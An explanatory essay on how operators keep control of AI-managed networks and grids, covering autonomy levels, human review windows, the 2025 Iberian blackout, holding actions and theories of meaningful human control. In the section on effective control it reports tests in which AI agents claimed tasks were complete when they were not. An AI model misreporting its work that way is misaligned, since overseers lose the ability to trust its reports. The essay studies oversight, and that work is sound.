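# Operator Control and Accountability in AI-Managed Infrastructure

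## Infrastructure that corrects itself and the people who run it

In AI-managed infrastructure, which may be a mobile network, a cloud platform or a power grid, a learned model or an AI agent chooses operational actions and may also carry them out. Many of these actions reroute traffic, restart a component or change a setting to bring a service back within its limits, often before anyone could have looked at the problem. The operator, the organisation that runs the service, answers to customers and regulators for the result whether or not a person was involved. Its operating staff are the people in the control room or on call who watch the service and intervene in it.

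Cloud companies automate repairs of this kind, as Microsoft does with its autonomous incident system, but the arrangement is easiest to see in telecom because the industry has written standards for it and tracks its progress. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates an early milestone in this kind of automation to 1962, when AT&T opened a control centre in New York from which staff could watch switching and routing across the long-distance telephone network. Later control rooms added alarms that went off when a measurement crossed a threshold. For decades after that, people still made most of the decisions, with software used mainly for monitoring.

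### What the operator promises

Quality of service (QoS) is the measurable performance that an operator promises its users: how long data takes to arrive (delay, or latency), how much of it is lost, how much gets through each second, and how much of the time the service works. A latency bound is the longest delay the promise allows. The average delay can be within the bound even when some packets exceed it. If 99 packets of a video call each arrive in 10 milliseconds and the hundredth takes 200, the average is about 12 milliseconds, but the call may still stutter.

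*Autonomous network operations* (Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues, 2026), an article from the equipment vendor Ericsson, describes a service-level objective as a measurable target over a set time, such as for delay or throughput, and a service-level agreement as the contractual obligation to a customer. Missing an objective is an engineering problem, but an operator that breaks an agreement may owe money.

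In *6G*, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile propose a premium consumer service for games and live events with a delay of at most 20 milliseconds and availability of 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. For remote machinery, they cite a draft international requirement of 1 millisecond across the radio network, with no more than one small packet in 100,000 failing to arrive in time. These are targets for the next generation of networks, and they show that the industry is aiming for systems that leave little room for a person to intervene.

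### One congested cell, corrected twice

A cell is the area that one radio transmitter serves on one frequency. Suppose a football match ends and several thousand people in the same cell take out their phones. The operator has promised to keep the delay on video calls under 100 milliseconds, but it has already reached 80 and is still rising.

The correction takes four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) traces them to autonomic computing, a research programme for computers that manage themselves.

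In the version where staff decide, counters in the base station record rising load and delay, and an alarm appears in the control room. An engineer then has to work out the cause, because a crowd, radio interference and a faulty link behind the mast can all slow phones down. Johnston and colleagues describe this stage as slow, tiring work across several dashboards, with most repairs starting after users have already noticed the problem. Once the engineer concludes that the crowd is the cause, one option is to tilt the antenna downwards, which makes better use of the cell's capacity but shrinks its coverage. Another is to change the handover offset, the threshold at which a phone switches to a neighbouring cell, so that phones leave the crowded cell sooner, though this adds load to the neighbouring cell. The engineer picks one, runs the script that applies it and watches the counters again.

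An AI controller follows the same steps without a person making the decisions. It reads the counters continuously. A model trained on earlier match days forecasts that delay will pass 100 milliseconds in ten minutes, so the controller compares a few possible adjustments, changes the handover offset and measures again. If the neighbouring cell starts to fill, the controller reverses part of the change. An engineer may read about it in a log the next morning.

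That second version is a closed loop, a control process that measures the system, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person. The second measurement closes the loop. A script that adds capacity every Saturday at five o'clock, whether or not there is a crowd, is what Zhang and colleagues call open-loop automation, because nothing that happens afterwards can correct it.

Rakuten Mobile runs a loop of this kind, though to save energy rather than to relieve congestion. As Soldani and colleagues describe it, the system collects performance and configuration data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand, and decides cell by cell what it can switch off. It can only reduce a 4G cell from four transmitting antennas to two, or take a 5G cell out of service and later bring it back. A 5G cell that is off produces no performance data, so the system also monitors the 4G layer underneath. If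 quality falls, it reverses the change and waits before trying again. After repeated failures, it stops acting on that equipment and opens a ticket for the staff.

### Rules, learned controllers and language-model agents

Three quite different technologies can make the decisions. The oldest is the fixed rule, such as "if load stays above 80% for ten minutes, change the offset by a set amount." Someone wrote the rule, and anyone can read it and predict what it will do. But fixed rules are of limited use in radio networks, which have too many settings. According to ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a specification from the European telecom standards body, the settings that affect users' data rates have wide ranges, influence one another and combine in very many ways.

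A learned controller replaces written rules with patterns that a model has found in past or simulated data. It can handle combinations of conditions that no engineer listed. But according to Belter and Głąbowski, it also gives the operator a new source of uncertainty, because its decisions depend on a learned model of a network that keeps changing. In its first years in telecom, AI mostly provided forecasts and recommendations, and people or fixed procedures still determined the final decision.

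Language-model agents are a more recent development. They work with written records (tickets, manuals, change records) as well as measurements, and they can call software tools in sequence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloud service that breaches its latency target just after a routine software update. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns them, runs a few queries on logs and traces, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any step that would alter the live system must then pass separate checks, and is applied first to a small part of the system with a rollback prepared.

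Systems with more sophisticated reasoning do not necessarily have more authority to act. Zhang and colleagues compare a threshold alarm system, Google's B4 (which steers traffic between the company's data centres) and a language-model assistant that drafts network changes. B4 can act by itself within a defined scope, although it uses explicit optimisation and does not learn. The assistant is far better at gathering evidence and explaining itself, but it cannot commit changes.

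### Who stands around the loop

The operator holds the licence and the customer contracts, and it employs or hires the operating staff. Other companies usually build much of the system those staff monitor. When the Danish operator TDC NET put automatic energy saving into live use in May 2024, the software came from its equipment vendor, Ericsson, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. A cloud company may run the servers, and a model supplier may license the language model. The regulator sets duties for the operator and can ask for an explanation when the service fails. The users who lose service in a failure range from a person with a phone to a factory with a service-level agreement.

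Soldani and colleagues argue that an operator should own its control software, network data and policies, and buy generic cloud capacity as a commodity. They make an exception for the largest AI models, which they expect operators to license. So even an operator that follows their advice may have to answer for a choice produced by a model it did not build. Where a vendor manages the whole AI platform, they suggest that operators consider contract terms that give them the right to switch suppliers, model documentation and full access to the training data.

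People at the operator usually have one of three roles in an automated action. They approve it before it happens, supervise it with the power to step in, or learn about it afterwards from a log or report. In the football example, the engineer who must click "apply" is approving, the one who watches the offset change on a screen and can reverse it is supervising, and the one who reads the log the next morning is learning about it afterwards.

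Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a five-step scale of delegation. The steps are manual operation, approval of each proposal, supervised handling of routine cases, action without approval inside stated limits, and self-government within a declared domain. One operator can use several steps at the same time, approving changes to the core network by hand while radio settings adjust automatically. Johnston and colleagues want staff at every stage to be able to approve or override an action, issue a corrected goal, and pause the automation or undo its work. A role can include these powers without giving staff effective control, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, foresee its main effects and change its course in time.

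### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

The telecom industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5, modeled on the one for self-driving cars. The ETSI specification splits the work into five kinds of task and classifies each by who does it. The industry calls a goal, such as a delay target for a district, an "intent". A person or system must translate it into detailed instructions.

| Level | Execution | Monitoring | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
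|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

For the congested cell, the largest change comes between Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, a person chooses the new offset and the system applies it. At Level 3, the system makes part of the choice under rules that people have set. At Level 4, it makes the whole choice, and people still help set the goal. ETSI adds in a note that, at every level, a decision a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting one that the system generated, but the note does not require anyone to review decisions.

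### How far deployment has got in 2026

TM Forum, the industry association that certifies autonomy levels, has published two sets of figures that seem to contradict each other. At its Innovate Asia 2026 event, it reported that the number of Level 4 certifications had risen within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, with 87% of them in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). But Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* (2026) reports that when TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for a March 2026 report, only 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

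A certificate covers one job in one part of a network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes how NBN Co, the Australian broadband operator, earned its certificate with Ericsson for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. The system predicts the problem, isolates the cause and applies a fix with automatic rollback, without people "in the standard operational flow". Everything outside that flow still requires staff on duty. An operator can hold two such certificates and remain at Level 2 or 3 overall.

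A certificate also does not measure results. Rakuten Mobile's energy loop scored a full 4.0, but Soldani and colleagues state that TM Forum validated the assessment method and the supporting evidence, not the network's performance. The public register marks the scenario as partial and the scoring tool as an alpha version. The energy saving of roughly 20% is the operator's own estimate.

Surveys of whole companies disagree widely. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, using 2025 survey data, found an average level of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4 and 22% expecting to reach it within three years. Accenture, which Fierce Network also quotes, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. These figures rest largely on companies grading themselves, and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool excessively subjective. The typical operator is probably near Level 2,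 but that estimate could be off by at least a level.

Averages can be low even when there is a great deal of automatic action in particular places. T-Mobile's technology chief said that the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in the United States in January 2026. Spread over three days, that would be about one every nine seconds. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed human review of exceptions.

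Old equipment is part of what holds operators back. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60% of respondents rated automation across different parts of the network as very challenging, and 61% said the same of data quality. Many operators also lack evidence that their AI is trustworthy. In a separate survey of 130 operators by TM Forum (2026) and IBM, 72% believed it was, but only 14% could produce evidence.

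Language-model agents have less published evidence behind them, even though almost a third of TM Forum's respondents had already brought generative AI into network operations. Bilal and colleagues reviewed work published up to late August 2026 and kept 185 records, of which 28 test a language-model component or agent directly on operational tasks. Thirteen of the 28 are operational systems. One only retrieves information, seven use tools to diagnose faults, and five may propose changes or make limited ones. None demonstrates broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none tests the full chain from a proposal through an independent check and execution to a complete rollback. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run agents they never describe in public, so actual use may well exceed what has been published. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, or how well those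 agents behave.

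## How much time a person has to review a corrective action

In the football example, the AI controller changed the handover offset by itself, and an engineer read about it the next morning. The engineer could have approved the change first only if the review window was long enough. This window is the time between detecting a fault and the last moment a correction can still prevent unacceptable harm.

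Several things have to happen inside that window. A system notifies a person, who has to understand the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Detection comes before the window opens, but it uses up the same time, because harm starts to build when the fault begins and not when somebody notices it. Counting from the start of the fault, a person can review the correction beforehand only if:

time to detect + notify + understand + decide + execute ≤ time until unacceptable harm

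A slow detector shortens the review window by the length of its delay. Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving loop collects data every 15 minutes, so a problem that begins just after one collection may not appear in the data for almost 15 minutes. The time allowed for execution has to include the time a correction takes to work. Soldani and colleagues distinguish the duration of an action from the time the affected measurement needs to settle, and the settling time is what counts here. An engineer can change a handover offset in seconds, but phones may take minutes to leave the crowded cell.

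Suppose the engineer has ten minutes before delay on video calls is forecast to pass 100 milliseconds. The alarm takes one minute to reach her, finding the cause takes five, choosing a remedy takes one, and the change needs two to take effect. That adds up to nine minutes, so she can review the action with a minute to spare. If she spends two minutes finishing another job first, the total rises to eleven and she no longer has time to review it.

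Those times are invented, and measured ones are hard to find. Soldani and colleagues divide an automated response into detection, classification, policy decision, model reasoning, execution and verification, and list all six as not measured. An operator that wants to know whether its staff could review an action in time will probably have to measure the steps itself.

### A late packet and a late decision

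3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, gives each type of 5G traffic a packet delay budget, an upper limit on how long a packet should take between the phone and the far edge of the operator's core network. The budget is 100 milliseconds for a voice call, 50 for real-time games and 10 for some kinds of factory automation. These limits apply to individual packets and are not deadlines for management decisions. A corrective action addresses the condition that is making packets late, not the packets already delayed, and that condition may last for seconds or for days.

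The deadline for a corrective action depends on how long the service may stay outside its limits. Suppose a contract requires 99% of packets to arrive within 100 milliseconds. If the operator measures this over each hour, a fault that delays every packet can last 36 seconds without breaching the contract, assuming steady traffic and no other faults. If the operator measures it over a 30-day month, the same fault can last 7.2 hours, which leaves time for a person to review the action. The hourly measurement does not.

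Soldani and colleagues point out that contracts therefore need to state the measurement period. Their proposed premium service, with a 20-millisecond delay and 99.99% availability, does not yet have one, so nobody could work out from the published target how long staff would have to respond.

Availability promises are easier to convert into time:

| Availability | Downtime allowed per year | Average per month |
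|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 44 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds |

If staff need 15 minutes to correct an outage, the operator can have three such outages a year and still meet a 99.99% availability target. At 99.999%, one such outage uses up almost three years of allowed downtime. An operator that promises 99.999% can't rely on people to respond first to a complete outage, though it may still rely on them for faults that slow the service without stopping it.

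When an outage causes harm that good service during the rest of the year can't offset, the operator has to work out the deadline from what happens to the user. For example, a caller who can't reach an ambulance isn't helped by eleven months of reliable service, and a robot arm that halts after 50 milliseconds without a signal will halt even if the contract allows a longer interruption.

### Control loops that run faster than people

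Many control loops in radio networks act too fast for a person to follow each action. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), a specification for radio networks built from different vendors' parts, describes three speeds of control. Loops inside the base station can run in less than 10 milliseconds, such as the scheduler, which decides which phones send and receive at each moment. A "near-real-time" controller runs loops that take roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second, using data about individual phones or cells. A "non-real-time" controller in the management system runs loops that take a second or more, and sets policies for the near-real-time one. ETSI gives these as typical times that vary with the use.

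Language-model agents are also too slow for the fastest loops. Soldani and colleagues assume that such an agent needs seconds to reach a decision. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) describes open-ended agents as poorly suited to scheduling, handover and interference control without strict safety limits, and says they will likely work above the real-time loops. An operator therefore has to leave the fastest actions to smaller controllers working within limits tested in advance, whether it trusts people or agents more.

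A fast control loop does not always mean that a wrong or late decision will soon cause harm. ETSI requires base stations to keep providing service if the near-real-time controller fails, though they may lose some of its optimisation. Such a controller may run every 100 milliseconds because radio conditions change that quickly, and a missed cycle may reduce capacity only slightly. An operator can learn from the loop time how often a decision recurs, but has to find out separately what happens if the decision is wrong or late.

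Stability is another reason for people to work more slowly than the loops they supervise. ETSI notes that, for any one use, the management loop must be significantly slower than the control loop beneath it for the system to be stable. Otherwise the two loops can react to each other's half-finished changes. An engineer who reset a controller's target every few seconds would have the same problem, because she would never see the settled effect of her last change.

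### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in voltage rules, and generators that reduced output or disconnected too quickly. AI did not cause the blackout, but the case is relevant here because investigators have documented it almost second by second, and because a correction that could have helped was available but people had to switch it on.

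The collapse began with high voltage. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work, and a surplus of it raises voltage. Generators can absorb some of the surplus, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that staff connect to the grid when voltage is high. Protection systems disconnect generators when voltage goes too high. That day, each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and triggered the next disconnection.

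ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), as presented in the panel's media briefing, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power on the grid oscillates, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation spreads across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
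| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |
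| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, goes down |

Staff had 81 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the alternating-current lines, and only 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand, and according to ENTSO-E they could not connect the rest in time. pv magazine reports that they also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, which would have delayed them in detecting and understanding the problem.

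Speed alone would not have been enough. Automatic defence plans disconnected customers in both countries as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, in which the grid's frequency falls, and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

Grid staff in Spain and France did have time to act earlier, during the oscillations. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations as intended but also raised the voltage. Some shunt reactors had also been disconnected because voltage dipped during the oscillations, and these were among the reactors still disconnected when voltage climbed a few minutes later.

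How long staff have to review a corrective action depends on what counts as the fault. In the Iberian blackout, if the fault was the voltage rise at 12:32, nobody had time to review anything. But voltage had been varying more than usual since about 9:00 that morning, and the first significant swings came at around 10:30. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the ENTSO-E panel argues signs of a weakened grid should prompt action before the next incident. An operator that treats lost safety margin as a fault gives its staff minutes or hours to review a response. The panel's simulations also indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and an operator can arrange those reserves months ahead.

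Power Magazine reports a recommendation that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically, while Enlit describes a recommendation only to analyse the question in detail and consider a common European approach. Automatic switching wouldn't need AI, because a fixed voltage threshold could trigger it. The panel did not assign legal liability, and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, insists that it did not fail.

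### A million decisions a day

Even when each action leaves plenty of time, there may be too many actions for people to review. Soldani and colleagues assume about one million configuration decisions a day for a dense national network, a number they call illustrative, not measured. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 8,300 hours a day, or roughly 1,040 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Thirty seconds is enough to read a proposal and click a button. If staff spent ten minutes on each one to check the cause, they would need more than 20,000 shifts a day.

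The same assumption covers between 100,000 and one million cells, or one to ten decisions per cell per day. The decisions for any one cell may therefore be hours apart, and only the total rules out individual review. That total of one million daily decisions must exclude the fast loops described above, because a single loop that decides ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day.

T-Mobile's roughly 30,000 antenna adjustments during the January 2026 winter storm would have taken 250 hours to review at 30 seconds each. If the storm lasted three days and the adjustments came evenly, four reviewers on duty around the clock could have kept up. But the adjustments probably came in bursts, as damage and traffic surges do, and a burst creates a queue. If 100 proposals reach ten people at once, the last answers come five minutes later at 30 seconds per review. That wait uses up part of the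 time available for review, so a person may be unable to review an action in time during a storm even if they could on a quiet day.

In *Operator-Controlled 6G*, Soldani (2026) expects 6G networks to produce more decisions than any operations team could process by hand, so he wants AI agents to act without approval for each action while people handle policy and exceptions. His employer's group sells network software to other operators, which gives it a commercial interest in that conclusion. The arithmetic is still sound for anything close to a million decisions, but no published measurement supports that figure.

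Staff could still review a share of the decisions. Checking one in a thousand would mean 1,000 a day, or about one shift's work at 30 seconds each. But someone has to write the rule that selects them, and any harmful action the rule misses will go ahead without anyone seeing it.

### Authorising, vetoing and waiting

How a person can take part in a corrective action depends on how much time there is to review it. The times in this table are rough judgements for typical cases, and a particular service could need a faster or slower decision.

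| Action | Time for the decision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling phones within a cell | Milliseconds | Authorise it beforehand, within limits |
| Connecting shunt reactors during a fast voltage rise | Seconds | Authorise it beforehand, within limits |
| Changing a handover offset on a ten-minute forecast | Minutes | Veto it, if the evidence is ready |
| Withdrawing a faulty update from a small part of a cloud service | Minutes | Veto it, if the evidence is ready |
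| Switching off lightly used cells to save energy | Hours | Approve it, preferably in batches |
| Planning new capacity | Weeks | Approve it after a full review |

When an action leaves only minutes for review, most of the useful work has to happen before the person sees the alarm. The engineer in the football example spent five of her nine minutes finding the cause. If the alarm had come with the load counters, a list of causes already ruled out, the expected effect on the neighbouring cell and a tested way to undo the change, she might have needed only one minute to understand the problem, leaving five of the ten minutes to spare. A separate problem is that she might not really check a case that a machine has prepared for her.

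The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. An action that needs approval does not go ahead without a response, while one that is only subject to a veto does. When automatic checks cannot clear an action, Soldani and colleagues have the system queue it for human review and deny it if nobody responds within a set time. That works well if doing nothing is safe. During a fast voltage rise, however, letting a request to connect a reactor expire would have left the voltage climbing. Before choosing a default, an operator has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from no action, and the right default can differ between two actions on the same equipment.

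### Holding actions

When a person has too little time to review a corrective action, the operator can sometimes gain more time by having the controller take a holding action by itself. A holding action is a temporary, reversible step that limits the harm while a person decides on the lasting correction.

Suppose a router begins to drop packets on a link between two data centres. The service will fall below its guaranteed level in two minutes, but staff need 15 minutes to decide whether to restart the router, which would briefly cut off every customer connected to it. The controller moves the traffic to a backup route, which adds 6 milliseconds of delay but stays within the latency limit. The backup has enough capacity until the evening peak, an hour away. The controller leaves the riskier action, the restart, to staff, who now have about an hour to decide instead of two minutes.

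Soldani and colleagues propose a safety design that normally blocks all actions if the system that checks them stops working. A few prepared responses (slowing traffic down, isolating a component and withdrawing an agent's access rights) remain available, because otherwise an attacker could prevent the network from defending itself by stalling the checks. The operator approves these responses in advance and tests them in a simulation of the network. They expire after a set time, the system limits how often it can use them, and each use counts as a top-priority incident. No one has yet tested the design against an attack.

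A holding action has risks. While the backup route carries the traffic, a second failure would leave no spare route. If the action expires before anyone has decided what to do next, the original fault comes back, possibly at a busier hour, so staff need a warning before the expiry.

The operator must also be able to reverse an action in the time available. In Spain, staff could undo the disconnection of the shunt reactors simply by reconnecting them, but this took longer than the collapse did. The same applies to the measures that damped the oscillations, which left less voltage margin for the next problem. A useful test for a holding action is whether the operator could undo it during the next fault as well as in calm conditions. Undoing it restores the settings but not what users lost in the meantime, such as a call that dropped when the route changed.

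### Is the urgency overstated?

The case for acting without people arguably rests on a few extreme examples. Many incidents last for hours, and many optimisations could wait until the next working day. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026), which argues for mobile networks run by teams of AI agents, acknowledges that people still have to do fault triage, configuration updates and capacity planning directly. Networks already run this way, so human speed can't be an obstacle everywhere. Belter and Głąbowski also accept that people could manage networks while changes came slowly enough. Their case for automation rests on the growing variety and number of changes as well as on speed, so it doesn't show that any particular action is urgent.

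The part of the objection about long incidents is weaker, because a long incident can still have a short review window. The blackout lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, but once the voltage began to rise, operators had less than 90 seconds to prevent it. Staff had hours for careful planning only after the power was out. They needed that time for the restoration, because several attempts to restart regions independently failed and those regions had to draw power from their neighbours. Still, this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and one case cannot show how often operators face windows this short.

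For optimisations, the objection is largely right. If nobody approves an energy-saving change overnight, the cells stay on and the operator pays for more electricity, but users lose nothing. There are still too many cells for an engineer to approve each change separately. Instead, she could approve a list each afternoon that shows which cells may switch off that night and sets a minimum level of service for each area, leaving the exact timing to the controller. She would have hours to study the list, and if she was not satisfied, the operator could leave every cell on until the next day.

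## What it means for an operator to be in control

An engineer who approves an energy-saving list in the afternoon will probably be asleep when the controller switches off the first cell. Whether the operator is still in control that night depends on what its staff can see, predict and change, and on how quickly they can do it.

### The four parts of effective control

To control an AI system effectively, an operator needs to see what the system is doing, anticipate what it will do, and have the authority and time to intervene. An operator that lacks any one of these four can't make up for it with the others.

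To see what is happening, the operator has to measure the state of the service and record what the controller did to it. The operator needs some measurements that don't pass through the controller, because the controller's own reports can be wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which live AI agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed they were not.

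Foreseeing the main effects of a change doesn't require predicting every effect. An engineer who changes a handover offset should know roughly how many phones will move to the neighbouring cell, but she needn't know what will happen to each phone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where people who supervise an AI system can be unsure about parts of the situation if they know enough to prevent the harm they are there to prevent.

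To change what a system is doing, an operator needs both the authority to intervene and equipment that responds. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no difference. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where the person's actions are ignored by default. Authority is also useless without enough time to use it, as when an engineer needs eleven minutes and has only ten.

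Sterz and colleagues also require that the person can keep her attention on the job and wants to reduce the risk. These conditions concern individuals, but an operator can undermine them. For example, paying staff a bonus for every week the automation ran without interruption would give them a reason not to use their authority.

### Owning a network without controlling it

Formal control consists of ownership, contracts and administrator rights. It resembles what *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and ownership. The paper distinguishes this from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system and to make, validate and carry out decisions about it. It applies the distinction to regions and nations as well as operators.

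Suppose an operator owns every mast in a city, holds the administrator password for its AI controller, and has a contractual right to an explanation of any fault within 30 days. One evening the controller changes a handover offset and calls begin to drop. An engineer logs in and restores the old value, but the controller changes it back on its next cycle because its model still forecasts congestion. To stop this she has to lock the setting, and only the vendor's support team knows how. The operator still has all its formal rights, but for the next few hours the vendor's support team has more effective control of the network.

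Formal control matters because staff without permission to change a setting can't correct it, however well they understand it. Staff also need enough time to act. In April 2025, grid staff in Spain were responsible for connecting the remaining shunt reactors but ran out of time to do it.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of control over autonomous machines comes from the debate on weapons. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely enough that engineers could design for it. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters. They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking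 and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behavior would have changed appropriately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

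A controller for the congested football cell could fail in the same way. Suppose all its training data on crowds comes from Saturday matches, and it has learned to expect congestion on Saturday evenings. It performs well all season. Then the team plays away one Saturday, and the stadium hosts a concert the following Tuesday. A controller that tracks crowds would change the offset only on Tuesday, while one that tracks the calendar would change it only on Saturday. Both would have performed well during the season, so the operator has to test the controller on Saturdays without a crowd and on other days with one.

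A network controller also has to respond to more than staff commands. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones such as plans, values and norms. They discuss the 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry and killed the driver. The car responded to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. It did not respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a stop when he ignored its warnings. A controller can likewise carry out an engineer's every command and still fail to respond to the operator's commitment to keep emergency calls working. The reasons needn't belong to anyone on shift, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company or a state can be in control of a system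 that responds to its plans and rules.

Philosophers disagree about which reasons a system must track to be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under such control while it pursues bad goals. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp argues that it must track normative reasons, which are those that count for or against an action whether or not they move the person in charge. Suppose an operator deliberately accepts dead zones around a hospital to save electricity, and its controller creates them. On the first view the operator was in control, while on Veluwenkamp's the controller was tracking the wrong reasons. The first view suits questions of accountability better, because an operator that got exactly what it asked for shouldn't be able to claim that it had lost control.

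The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

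A vendor and an operator can split the two requirements in the same way. Suppose the vendor's engineers know their model has never handled a stadium with fewer than three neighbouring cells, but assume the operator will check where it runs. The operator's radio manager knows she will have to answer for the network, but believes the model works anywhere. No one meets both requirements, so the condition fails. The operator could fix this by training the manager, provided the vendor makes it possible for her to learn the model's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers are obliged to make this possible.

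Neither tracking nor tracing requires a system to respond within a given time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds faithfully to a driver on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes. If the driver wants to steer away from a crater, the vehicle tracks that reason but may still end up in the crater. Effective control therefore also requires the ability to change course before the harm occurs.

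### The case for control through policy

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each action, and equipment vendors now argue that operators should mostly stop doing so. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, executives from Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all argue that the operator should set the goals, permissions and risk limits, and AI agents should decide within them. "The operator's policy must govern the outcome," says Oguz Sunay of Nokia, who wants human judgement for governance and approval, not for every routine decision. Ericsson has designed its management software in a similar way. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes a blueprint in which agents coordinate network changes from a single stated intent.

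These companies sell the systems they describe, but at least one operator takes a similar position. Alex Harmand, a manager at Telefónica, says in RCR Wireless News' *Telefónica on making Open Gateway APIs agent-ready* (2026) that agents must work strictly within constraints the operator defines and should never be "self-authorizing entities". Telefónica had by then tested such agents only in a laboratory, on fraud prevention.

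Baum and colleagues make the strongest philosophical argument for controlling an agent through a written agenda. There is little point in delegating to an agent if a person reviews its every action, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may not see harm until it has built up. So she has to exercise much of her control before the agent starts, by writing the agenda. The agenda states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision to a person. Afterwards she checks the agent's actions against the agenda and revises it.

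Managers have long delegated to people by setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. A manager can also ask a subordinate whether she understands why something matters, and she can draw on years of professional training to answer. But Baum and colleagues argue that operators can't reliably correct an AI agent through such conversations, so operators have to write down much that a human team would take for granted.

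An engineer can examine only a small share of a million daily decisions, often under pressure, whereas a policy, such as a limit on how far an antenna may tilt, applies to all of them. The operator can also debate and test the policy without that pressure before putting it into effect. On this argument, an operator that governs by policy could have more control than one that approves actions individually, as long as the controller obeys the policy and the policy is good.

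### Cases the policy leaves out

Baum and colleagues use the example of an AI secretary that works for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. Most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The researcher cares deeply about supervising students but never wrote that down.

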